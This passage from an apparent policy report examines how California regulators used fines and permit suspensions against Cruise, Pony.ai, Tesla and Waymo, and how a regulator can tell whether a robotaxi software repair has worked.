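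California's new notices of noncompliance will raise the same measurement problems. Police could write more of them in 2027 than in 2026 because the cars are driving worse, because the fleets have grown or because officers have become used to the form. Dividing by miles driven would correct for fleet size but not for police habits. The DMV could get a better measure by drawing a random sample of driving hours from each developer's records and having its own staff count the violations. It could then compare such samples from before and after a fine or restriction to see whether the cars' driving had changed.

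## Permit suspensions: Cruise, Pony.ai and Tesla

California has suspended too few driverless permits for anyone to study suspensions the way economists studied fines at paper mills, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The best documented is Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), which lost its driverless permits in October 2023 and never got them back. Regulators, prosecutors and a law firm that Cruise hired all examined the same few weeks, and they left an unusually detailed record of what the company knew and what it told the officials who could shut it down.

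### Blocked streets and a smaller fleet

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates for-hire transportation, allowed Cruise to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and were in a collision with a fire truck.

Fines are best suited to frequent, mostly minor violations such as blocking streets, but the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It did neither, and instead got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, though Cruise knew the DMV could take either step if it refused. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order such a cut.

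The remaining cars drove no better than before, and a smaller fleet does nothing about a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

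Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the cause. The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly before the impact but then classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car didn't recognize that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise published these findings in January 2024 along with the law firm's report.

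The car could have dragged the pedestrian farther, because its software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet, according to the technology writer Luu's notes on the law firm's report. It stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the software misclassified the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor failure.

On 2 October, a Cruise car injured a pedestrian for the first time in more than five million miles of driving. A per-violation penalty has little effect on a fault this rare, because the fault had caused no known injury to fine Cruise for until that day, and then only one.

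### What the regulators saw

Cruise's staff worked through the night. Luu's notes give this sequence for the next day:

| 3 October 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An employee writes in a chat channel with 77 members that the car drove forward after it had stopped |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 employees attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | A 45-second video showing the dragging appears in the chat channel |
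| 6:45 a.m. | The chief executive and the head of communications decide not to release the full video or change the press statement |
| 10:05 to 11:30 a.m. | Cruise begins separate briefings for the mayor's transportation adviser, NHTSA, and the DMV with the Highway Patrol; connection problems interrupt the video |
| 12:40 p.m. | Safety and engineering staff raise the question of grounding the fleet; the chief executive and the chief operating officer say no |
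| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise uploads the full video to NHTSA |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written crash report with NHTSA that omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | Cruise shows the full video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who notice the dragging and ask about it |

The DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again, and the DMV learned this from another government agency, which it didn't name. When the DMV asked for a fuller video on 10 October, Cruise offered to share its screen. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a different, nine-minute recording before uploading the one they had requested.

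By that time NHTSA had held the full video for ten days and Forbes had reported the dragging, so the agency that could suspend Cruise's permit was among the last to get the evidence.

On 3 October a Cruise employee telephoned a CPUC analyst and said the car had stopped immediately on impact, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). The commission also had to wait for video, which it requested on 5 October and received on 19 October. Cruise employees told the law firm that the CPUC had turned down an earlier offer of the full video. The analyst who sent the request swore, in *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (2023), that Cruise had never offered her any footage unprompted. Both accounts could be true, because a different analyst took the 3 October call.

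### The suspension order

On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing, with immediate effect. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) listed four legal grounds:

| Permit | Ground |
|---|---|
| Commercial service | The vehicles' performance showed that they were not safe for public operation |
| Commercial service | Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology |
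| Driverless testing | An act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public |
| Driverless testing | Cruise was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for people's safety |

The DMV cited the car's second movement as its safety reason for the suspension, arguing that a car that sets off with a person underneath it might respond badly to other accidents involving pedestrians. On misrepresentation, it wrote that Cruise's omission had made it harder to evaluate the cars. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers the same day.

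Phil Ting, who had not yet introduced his bill, had taken his first Cruise ride the week before. KQED reported that he wrote on social media that the car had seemed safe and cautious, but that he applauded the suspension. An ordinary ride could not have revealed a fault that appeared only after a particular kind of collision.

The suspension had no end date. To get its commercial permit back, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies", but the order didn't describe a test that the cars had to pass. The DMV didn't suspend Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company could still have tested a repair on California's roads.

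The suspension came 22 days after the crash. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first briefing, the DMV could have started its assessment ten days earlier. But the DMV also took 11 days to act once it had the full video, and the driverless service continued during that time. Although the DMV could suspend the permits immediately, its officials may have needed time to decide.

### Did Cruise mean to hide the dragging?

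Cruise's explanation rests on the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had tried to show the full video at each briefing and had planned to let it "speak for itself." Staff expected officials to see the dragging and ask about it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video at three meetings, and nobody from Cruise described what the video showed.

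The lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. They called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, and a fixation on correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the original collision.

Some of the evidence supports this account. At the afternoon meeting with San Francisco officials, the video played properly, and the officials saw the dragging and asked about it, as Cruise said it had expected. Cruise also gave NHTSA the full video that afternoon, which would be strange if it planned to hide the dragging from every regulator.

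A bad connection doesn't explain all of Cruise's omissions. The call to the CPUC involved no video, so the employee had to describe the crash, and left out the dragging. The written report to NHTSA also left it out, as did an update eight days later. According to Luu's notes, the paralegal who filed the update hadn't been told to add it. Cruise also kept giving the public an incomplete account after its leaders knew it was incomplete. When Forbes asked about the dragging on 5 October, the company declined to comment and stood by its earlier statement.

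The lawyers' investigation also had limits. Cruise paid for it, and the lawyers interviewed none of the regulators. Some former employees were unavailable, partly because of layoffs.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the deferred prosecution agreement in which Cruise accepted responsibility. Such an agreement lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's broader statement that the evidence did not show an attempt to hide the details of the accident from regulators. The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, though, because the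 charge concerned the written report and much of the law firm's analysis concerned the briefings.

Intent may not matter much for permit monitoring. The CPUC's rule against misleading it covers even omissions not meant to mislead. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the DMV briefing, including some who gave it, yet the DMV left without the most important fact about the crash. A company with such poor internal processes is an unreliable source of safety information even if everyone there is honest.

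### The fines

Three authorities later fined Cruise:

| Authority | Date | Fine | Reason | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding details of the crash for 15 days | More collision reports |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that omitted the dragging | Two years of extra reporting and regular meetings |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA | Three years of supervision and a safety compliance program |

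The three fines total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise reported or failed to report. None of these authorities fined Cruise for running over the pedestrian or dragging her. Cruise's settlement with her, for between $8 million and $12 million, was roughly four to six times that total.

The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum the commission could impose. Local News Matters reported that Cruise had first offered $75,000, more data on collisions, and copies of whatever it gave the DMV to get its permit back. Cruise raised its offer after the judge in charge of the case asked it to explain why it should not pay $112,500. The commission didn't carry out the independent investigation that San Francisco's transport agency wanted. The judge reasoned that a settlement would let staff oversee Cruise instead of fighting a long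 legal case, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

The $7,500 maximum comes from a law on passenger carriers. In its December ruling, the commission had also listed a law that allows up to $100,000 per offense, with each day counting separately, or $1.5 million for fifteen days. That law applies to public utilities when no other penalty covers the case, so Cruise could have argued that it didn't apply.

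The passenger-carrier law also allows the $7,500 fine "as an alternative to" canceling, revoking or suspending a permit, although a fine that small would hardly affect a robotaxi company. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, by ending Cruise's robotaxi work. At that rate, $7,500 would cover about four minutes of spending, and all three fines together would cover less than a day.

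NHTSA's settlement with Cruise may have mattered more for the surveillance it created than for the money. The *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024, required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage by zip code, its important software updates, and known traffic violations, whether or not they had led to a citation. California's 2026 rules require neither mileage by city nor regular reports on software updates. NHTSA doesn't issue operating permits to robotaxis. It obtained this information because Cruise faced penalties for its bad reports and agreed to more monitoring in the settlement.

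Cruise also had to review its older crash reports, and found four others that needed more detail, all involving low-speed crashes without serious injuries. GM pulled out of robotaxis less than eleven weeks after NHTSA signed the order, which left little time to see whether the extra monitoring worked.

### The recall, the halt and GM's exit

After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States, not only in California. It later paused manual driving and driving with safety drivers as well. By 2 November it had filed a recall covering 950 driving systems, its whole fleet according to IMPO's *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash*. It also updated the software to address the faults behind the dragging.

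SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Cruise's chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November, and that the company laid off 900 employees, about a quarter of its staff, in December. Nine others, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams, left over the response to the crash.

On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi work. (The Assembly committee dates the announcement to October, but GM's own statement says December.) GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own and focus on driver assistance for personal cars.

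The cost of Cruise's lost permit is difficult to estimate. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 and earned less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. It had already spent most of that money before the suspension, so those losses shouldn't be counted as a cost of the suspension. Cruise probably gave up little in fares, but it lost the chance to grow into a business that might one day repay GM. A suspension threatens a young company mainly by lowering its investors' expectations, so a calculation based on current fares would greatly understate the threat.

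### What the suspension achieved

Cruise's behavior before the suspension on 24 October is the best evidence that the suspension forced a correction. Its leaders knew about the dragging within hours and decided not to ground the fleet. On 13 October the company told NHTSA that a formal investigation was unwarranted. Within nine days of the suspension, Cruise halted driverless service nationwide and filed the recall.

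The suspension stopped the cars in California and probably led to the halt elsewhere. Its effect on the software repair is less certain. NHTSA had opened its investigation on 16 October and could have pressed for a recall without California's help. Cruise's engineers had also been studying the crash since the morning after it, and on the day of the suspension a spokesperson told KQED that they were looking for ways to improve the car's response. Without the suspension, they might have finished the repair at about the same time, but driverless cars would probably have kept carrying passengers in San Francisco until then.

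It is also hard to say how well the repair worked. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California, so the repaired software never drove without one in the city where the fault had appeared. The fault had appeared only after more than five million miles, so a few months of driving without incident would have been weak evidence anyway.

Critics of suspensions can point out that the DMV wanted a safer developer but removed one from the market. San Franciscans lost one of their two robotaxi services, and Waymo lost a competitor. But GM kept funding Cruise for more than 13 months after the suspension, and cited money and competition when it stopped. The suspension probably made both problems worse, because Cruise earned no robotaxi fares in California while Waymo kept operating there. A profitable company might have survived the same order. Cruise also chose to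 stop testing with safety drivers, which the DMV still allowed.

An open-ended suspension is still a risky way to make a company fix its system when that company depends on one investor. The DMV could not say when Cruise would return, so GM could not estimate how much more it would have to spend. The DMV might have reduced this uncertainty by stating in October what evidence it wanted and how quickly it would decide. Students in the inspection experiments complied less when release was unlikely, and GM may have reasoned the same way, though its statement does not mention the permit.

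Others think the DMV punished Cruise more for concealment than for its driving. SiliconANGLE's report said one accident alone should not have been enough for a suspension. After weeks of blocked streets in August, the DMV had negotiated a cut in Cruise's fleet, and every later fine was for bad reporting. If the engineers had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might well have settled for another temporary restriction while Cruise updated its software.

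The order only partly supports this view. The DMV gave the danger of the second movement as a separate ground for suspension, and it could have acted on that ground alone. Only one of the four grounds mentions misrepresentation, although the CPUC read another as also covering incomplete disclosure. The two complaints are also hard to separate. Once a regulator discovers that a company left the worst part of a crash out of its account, it has reason to wonder what the company left out of others. Cruise's reports were much of the evidence that its cars were safe, so doubts about their completeness also called the cars' safety into question.

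The most likely explanation is that the crash gave the DMV a reason to act and the missing footage made a milder response much harder to justify. A single case can't show whether the threat of suspension makes companies more inclined to hide such evidence.

### Pony.ai: a suspension without an injury

An earlier case suggests that the DMV will suspend a permit for bad driving alone. On 28 October 2021, a driverless test car belonging to Pony.ai, a startup backed by Toyota, hit a street sign on a median in Fremont, California, after turning right. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved. The DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit, according to The Robot Report. Pony.ai said it had reported the accident to the authorities immediately (Pandaily, 2022).

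A rounding error caused the Pony.ai crash. Computers store many numbers only approximately, so two calculations of the same quantity can differ by a tiny amount. A diagnostic check in Pony.ai's software wrongly flagged a harmless difference of this kind as the car being out of position. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the software had a safety defect and asked for a recall. Shepardson reported in *Startup Pony.ai agrees to automated driving software recall* that the company agreed in March 2022, and that the agency called it the first recall of an automated driving system. The recall covered only three cars, which Pony.ai had already repaired. According to the Assembly committee, the company had corrected the code immediately after the crash.

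The suspension may therefore have done little to bring about the repair. Pony.ai already had reasons to fix software that drove an empty car into a sign, and recalling three cars costs almost nothing. The suspension's main effect was to keep the cars from driving without a human while officials examined what had gone wrong.

By late 2022 the DMV had let Pony.ai resume testing with a safety driver, but it had also suspended the company a second time over a problem with its test drivers. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of California, and the committee doesn't explain why. California lost both Cruise and Pony.ai even though each had made its repair.

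The DMV probably would not have ignored the dragging of a pedestrian even if Cruise had been more open about it, since it acted against Pony.ai soon after a crash that damaged a sign and the front of a car. The two cases differ, however, because Pony.ai's permit covered testing, so the DMV didn't have to take a commercial service away from thousands of passengers. Pony.ai's reporting was also in question, as NHTSA said it would review whether the company's crash reports had been timely and accurate (Claims Journal, 2022).

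### Tesla: a suspension that never took effect

The DMV also licenses companies to make and sell cars, and it used that power against Tesla over the names of its driver-assistance features. From May 2021 Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although the cars needed constant human supervision. In November 2023 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV agreed that Tesla had broken the law but softened the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension on 16 December, so it would not take effect. The agency gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension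 would begin.

Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. On 17 February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would avoid the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

Tesla had a lot to lose because California is its largest American market, as Roy and Kirkham noted for Reuters. The DMV also made compliance easy by naming the word Tesla had to address, setting a deadline and stating what would happen if the company missed it. Cruise, by contrast, had received no date and no list of tests.

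Tesla complied about two months after the final decision, but more than two years after the DMV filed its accusations and nearly five years after the advertising began. The suspension was not the only possible reason for the change. Tesla had dropped Autopilot as a product across the United States and Canada in January, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), and may have had commercial reasons to do so.

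Changing a name is also much easier than correcting a fault in driving software. Tesla's engineers did not have to diagnose a fault, and the new name did not change how the cars drove. DMV staff could check the result by reading the company's website. The case shows that a company will respond to a credible threat to its license when the remedy is easy and clear. It is weak evidence of how Tesla would respond if the DMV demanded a difficult repair.

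Days after changing its marketing, Tesla asked a California court to overturn the DMV's decision. In its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, Tesla argued that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. If Tesla wins, it may be free to use the old names again.

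## One company under fines and under permit restrictions

Cruise, Pony.ai and Tesla were very different companies, so it is hard to tell how much the regulator influenced what each did. Waymo allows a closer comparison because its cars have repeatedly broken the law in three ways, and the company has faced different kinds of pressure over each. San Francisco fines the company for illegal parking. In Austin, Texas, its cars passed stopped school buses, and the company faced citations and two federal investigations. On freeways, its cars drove into construction zones, and California's DMV eventually restricted its permits.

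### Parking in San Francisco

A parking officer can ticket a car without knowing who parked it, so parking tickets never raised the legal question behind AB 1777. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, totaling $65,065. Between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, it gave the company 8,309 more, totaling $957,008, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The average fine was about $115.

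Waymo grew quickly over the same period, so an increase in tickets doesn't necessarily mean its cars parked worse. The best measure would be tickets per trip in the city, and dividing by fleet size is a rougher substitute. The national figures in this table come from Waymo's recall filings, starting with NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

| Period | San Francisco tickets per week | Bay Area fleet | National fleet |
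|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | No figure | About 1,200 (November) |
| 2025 | 80 | Over 800 (August) | About 3,100 (November) |
| 2026, to mid-July | 145 | Over 1,200 (late summer) | At least 3,900 (May) |

Between 2025 and 2026, weekly tickets rose by about 80 percent and the Bay Area fleet by about 50 percent, so tickets per car rose by roughly a fifth. The jump from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain by fleet growth, because tickets increased sevenfold while the national fleet grew about two and a half times. The San Francisco fleet may have grown faster than the rest, though. Each car may also be making more stops, and parking officers may have started looking out for Waymos. The figures don't prove that the cars' parking has worsened, but they provide no evidence that the fines have improved it.

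A few addresses account for many of the tickets. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) lists 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, or about one a day. It lists another 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street. At the average price, the North Point tickets alone cost Waymo more than all its San Francisco tickets in 2024.

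Fines ought to work well on a problem like this. Waymo could presumably keep its cars away from one curb by marking it as off limits on its map, without rewriting its driving software. Perhaps the company thinks a convenient place to pick up tourists is worth the fines. If officers catch one illegal stop in ten, each stop costs Waymo only $11.50 on average. There may also be no legal space nearby, in which case passengers would have to walk farther.

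Becker would accept the illegal stops if the fines covered the harm. The most common offense, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in stands reserved for buses and certain other vehicles. The harm from such a stop depends on whether a bus needed the space, which the ticket doesn't record.

Waymo says it pays its tickets "like any other driver" and is working with the city's transport agency on the problem. The safety researcher Phil Koopman doubts the fines matter, since "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." In 2026 the tickets have cost about $2 a day for each of its Bay Area cars. Even a small company might pay that if parking legally cost it more in lost rides.

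The tickets haven't stopped Waymo from expanding, either. Electrek reports that in the summer of 2026, California approved an expansion of the company's service across 18 counties.

### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, so a driver who illegally passes one is much more likely to be caught than most traffic offenders. The district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now sees a little over 7,000, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. The earlier figure is probably less reliable because the district didn't yet have the cameras, but human drivers seem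 to have responded to the citations.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are programmed not to hold up buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past while the stop arm was still out.

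Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, and the first citation followed three days later. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the fault while analyzing an increase in such incidents, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a special update and installed it between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

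Waymo pays about a hundred parking tickets a week, so a dozen traffic fines would hardly worry it. The citations may still have helped by drawing attention to the problem, much as fines seem to have worked as reminders at the paper mills. But Waymo had also found the fault on its own, a federal agency was investigating, and the company would not have wanted to be known for hitting a child. Any of these could have prompted the repair.

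Waymo told the school district on 5 November that the update was in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had occurred since then, and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo "disagreed".

The five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than the district thought. Waymo started installing the update on 5 November but didn't finish until 17 November, and it says the last citation related to the fault was on 14 November. Some of the cars that passed buses may still have been running the old software. If so, Waymo told the district too early that the problem was solved.

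Later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to Hafezizadeh. On 5 December Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company again refused to suspend service around schools. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

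### A second cause

The software update could not have removed the cause of one of the January violations. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

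This was the same kind of violation, but a different fault caused it. Even if the repair worked perfectly on the September software, the district would still have seen another Waymo pass a bus. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars had not stopped at all before passing. That doesn't fit the fault in Waymo's recall report, where cars stopped or slowed and then moved off too soon, so there may have been a third cause.

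Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, which helps Waymo's argument that taking its cars off the road would not make children safer. The company said that after the November update its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Its 24 violations were well under 1 percent of what the district's cameras would normally record in half a year, but Waymo's cars may have been an equally small share of Austin's traffic, so we can't tell from that percentage whether they were safer. The district could reply that one instruction from Waymo would have kept its whole fleet away from bus routes.

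The district had no permit to suspend, so when Waymo refused its request, the district was left exploring its "legal recourse". The state's options are less certain. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorization for commercial driverless service, but the requirement apparently did not apply until the spring of 2026. If so, Texas had no operating permit to suspend while the violations were happening.

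The federal agencies could investigate, and NHTSA demanded more information from Waymo by 20 January. On 3 March 2026 the NTSB was still trying to determine the probable cause of the 12 January violation and the similar incidents in Austin. It intends to issue safety recommendations, which a company is free to ignore. It mentioned NHTSA's evaluation but gave no outcome.

### Construction zones on freeways

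Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company improved how it dealt with planned closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger who was probably in one of them, wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police (SFist, 2026). The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide.

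These dates come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which attributes both restrictions to the committee. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV has since referred to a "prior restriction" after the May incidents. The DMV may have imposed its own restriction or may have meant Waymo's, so the May halt is uncertain evidence of what a permit regulator can achieve.

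The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. As with the school buses, the software had put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one. It gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards and so steered into the construction zone, or it failed to recognize the zone. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also enabled remote workers to help more.

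Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. It started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and opened freeways to passengers again in late July. The recall report describes what the new software does but gives no test results.

The cars made a similar mistake on 5 November, when three of them entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

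The DMV's ban on driverless freeway operation took effect on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident, but the public did not learn of it until 17 November. The DMV said it imposed the ban because the cars had kept entering places where people were working, despite the corrective measures taken after May. Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt and the cars had not hit anything. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance there.

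The ban is much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Most of Waymo's service continues, with more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets, though some passengers have longer journeys. Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. That is more guidance than Cruise got in October 2023, but "other situations" could cover almost anything, and the DMV has not said how long its review will take.

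### The three faults side by side

| | Parking in San Francisco | School buses in Austin | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outside pressure | Fines of about $115 | Camera citations, federal investigations and the district's demands | Federal recall process and the DMV's permit powers |
| Who found the violations | Parking officers | Waymo's monitoring, then the district's bus cameras | Waymo reviewed them within days; a passenger and other drivers publicized some |
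| Time to a halt | No halt | No halt; eight weeks to a full repair | Nine days in April, one day in May, six days in November |
| Violations after a claimed repair | No specific repair announced | Yes, including one caused by a remote worker | Yes, about three months after passengers returned |
| Evidence needed to resume | None | None, because service never stopped | Waymo's own assessment, as far as its report shows; since November, evidence that satisfies the DMV |

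The table seems at first to support permit restrictions. Of the dangerous places, Waymo stopped driving only on freeways, where California's DMV had power over it. It kept driving in the others, where it faced only fines and requests.

The April halt complicates this comparison. The first six incursions were in Arizona, where California's DMV has no authority, and Waymo restricted its freeway driving anyway. It had strong reasons to stop whatever any regulator might do, because a car traveling at speed among construction workers could easily kill someone and also put Waymo's passengers in danger. Passengers face much less danger when a car stops in a bus stand.

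The November events are better evidence for permit restrictions. Waymo had halted freeway driving the day after the May incursions, but it evidently didn't do so after the Burlingame incident, because one of its cars encountered the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 the next day. It may have reacted more slowly because fewer cars were involved than in May. This time the DMV ordered the cars off California's freeways, which its permit powers let it do without Waymo's agreement, and Waymo halted freeway driving elsewhere afterward.

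The Austin district's demand would also have burdened Waymo more than leaving the freeways did. It covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, across the area the district's buses serve. Waymo might have agreed to keep its cars off particular streets at particular times, and a permit regulator that had the bus routes could have ordered a restriction that narrow.

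The type of pressure doesn't explain how quickly the authorities learned of violations. The Austin district had no operating permit to rely on, but its bus cameras recorded what Waymo's cars did around its buses, nearly independently of the company. The district could therefore contradict Waymo's claim of a repair within two weeks without the company's data. California's DMV has more power, yet in its account of the 18 May incidents, Waymo doesn't say whether it discovered them itself or heard about them from police, passengers or the DMV.

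Regulators tend to keep their strongest powers for the most dangerous faults, which are also the faults a company most wants to fix. Three cases can't separate the effect of the regulator's power from the effect of the company's own motivation. The faults also differ in difficulty. Waymo could probably prevent hundreds of parking tickets by avoiding three addresses, while recognizing every arrangement of cones and signs on a dark freeway is a hard engineering problem. Even if the DMV's ban is a better incentive than a parking fine, the freeway fault may take longer to repair.

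The comparison also doesn't show what large fines would do. Nobody fined Waymo $20,000 for entering a construction zone, or $1,000 for stopping at North Point Street. If state law allowed it, San Francisco could test larger fines by raising them at some of the worst addresses and not at others. If Waymo's cars then avoided only the addresses with higher fines, the old fine would fairly clearly have been too low.

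### How to tell whether a repair has worked

Waymo announced repairs for both the school-bus and the freeway faults, and similar violations followed both times. This could mean that a repair failed, that it worked only in some situations, or that something else was causing the same kind of violation. A regulator has to tell these apart before it can decide whether to let a company resume operations.

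There were too few incidents before and after the freeway repair to establish whether it helped. Waymo's recall report lists freeway incursions on three days in roughly the first six months of public service, or one such day every two months. Passengers returned in late July, a little over three months before the Burlingame incident. If Waymo had changed nothing and incursions had kept occurring at random at the same rate, there would have been about a 20 percent chance of none in that time. The expected number of days with an incursion would have been about 1.6, and there was one.

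That estimate assumes the cars drove as much on freeways after July as before. If they drove more, the record after the update looks better. The report also mentions unspecified "other events", so the true rate before the update may have been higher. The DMV could settle both questions by asking for freeway miles and a full list of incidents.

More driving would give a firmer answer. To be 95 percent confident that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the freeway closures it meets, the DMV would need to see it meet about 3,000 closures without entering any. Waymo's cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day in May, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That figure isn't limited to freeways, though, and the cars can now drive on California's freeways only with a specialist aboard.

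The 3,000 closures would also have to differ from one another. Three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame, presumably because they ran the same software and encountered the same cones and signs. If a hundred cars pass one well-marked closure safely, the DMV learns little about how they would handle others. Waymo would do better to test on many kinds of closure, at night and in rain, than to send a large fleet past a few.

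Austin's parking-lot test had a similar weakness. Seven kinds of bus are a reasonable sample, but two cars in a parking lot for four hours can't reproduce a busy road where other drivers are passing the bus illegally. A test of the software alone would also have missed the mistake on 12 January, because a person made it. If a car relies on remote workers for help, a regulator has to test the workers' answers as well as the car.

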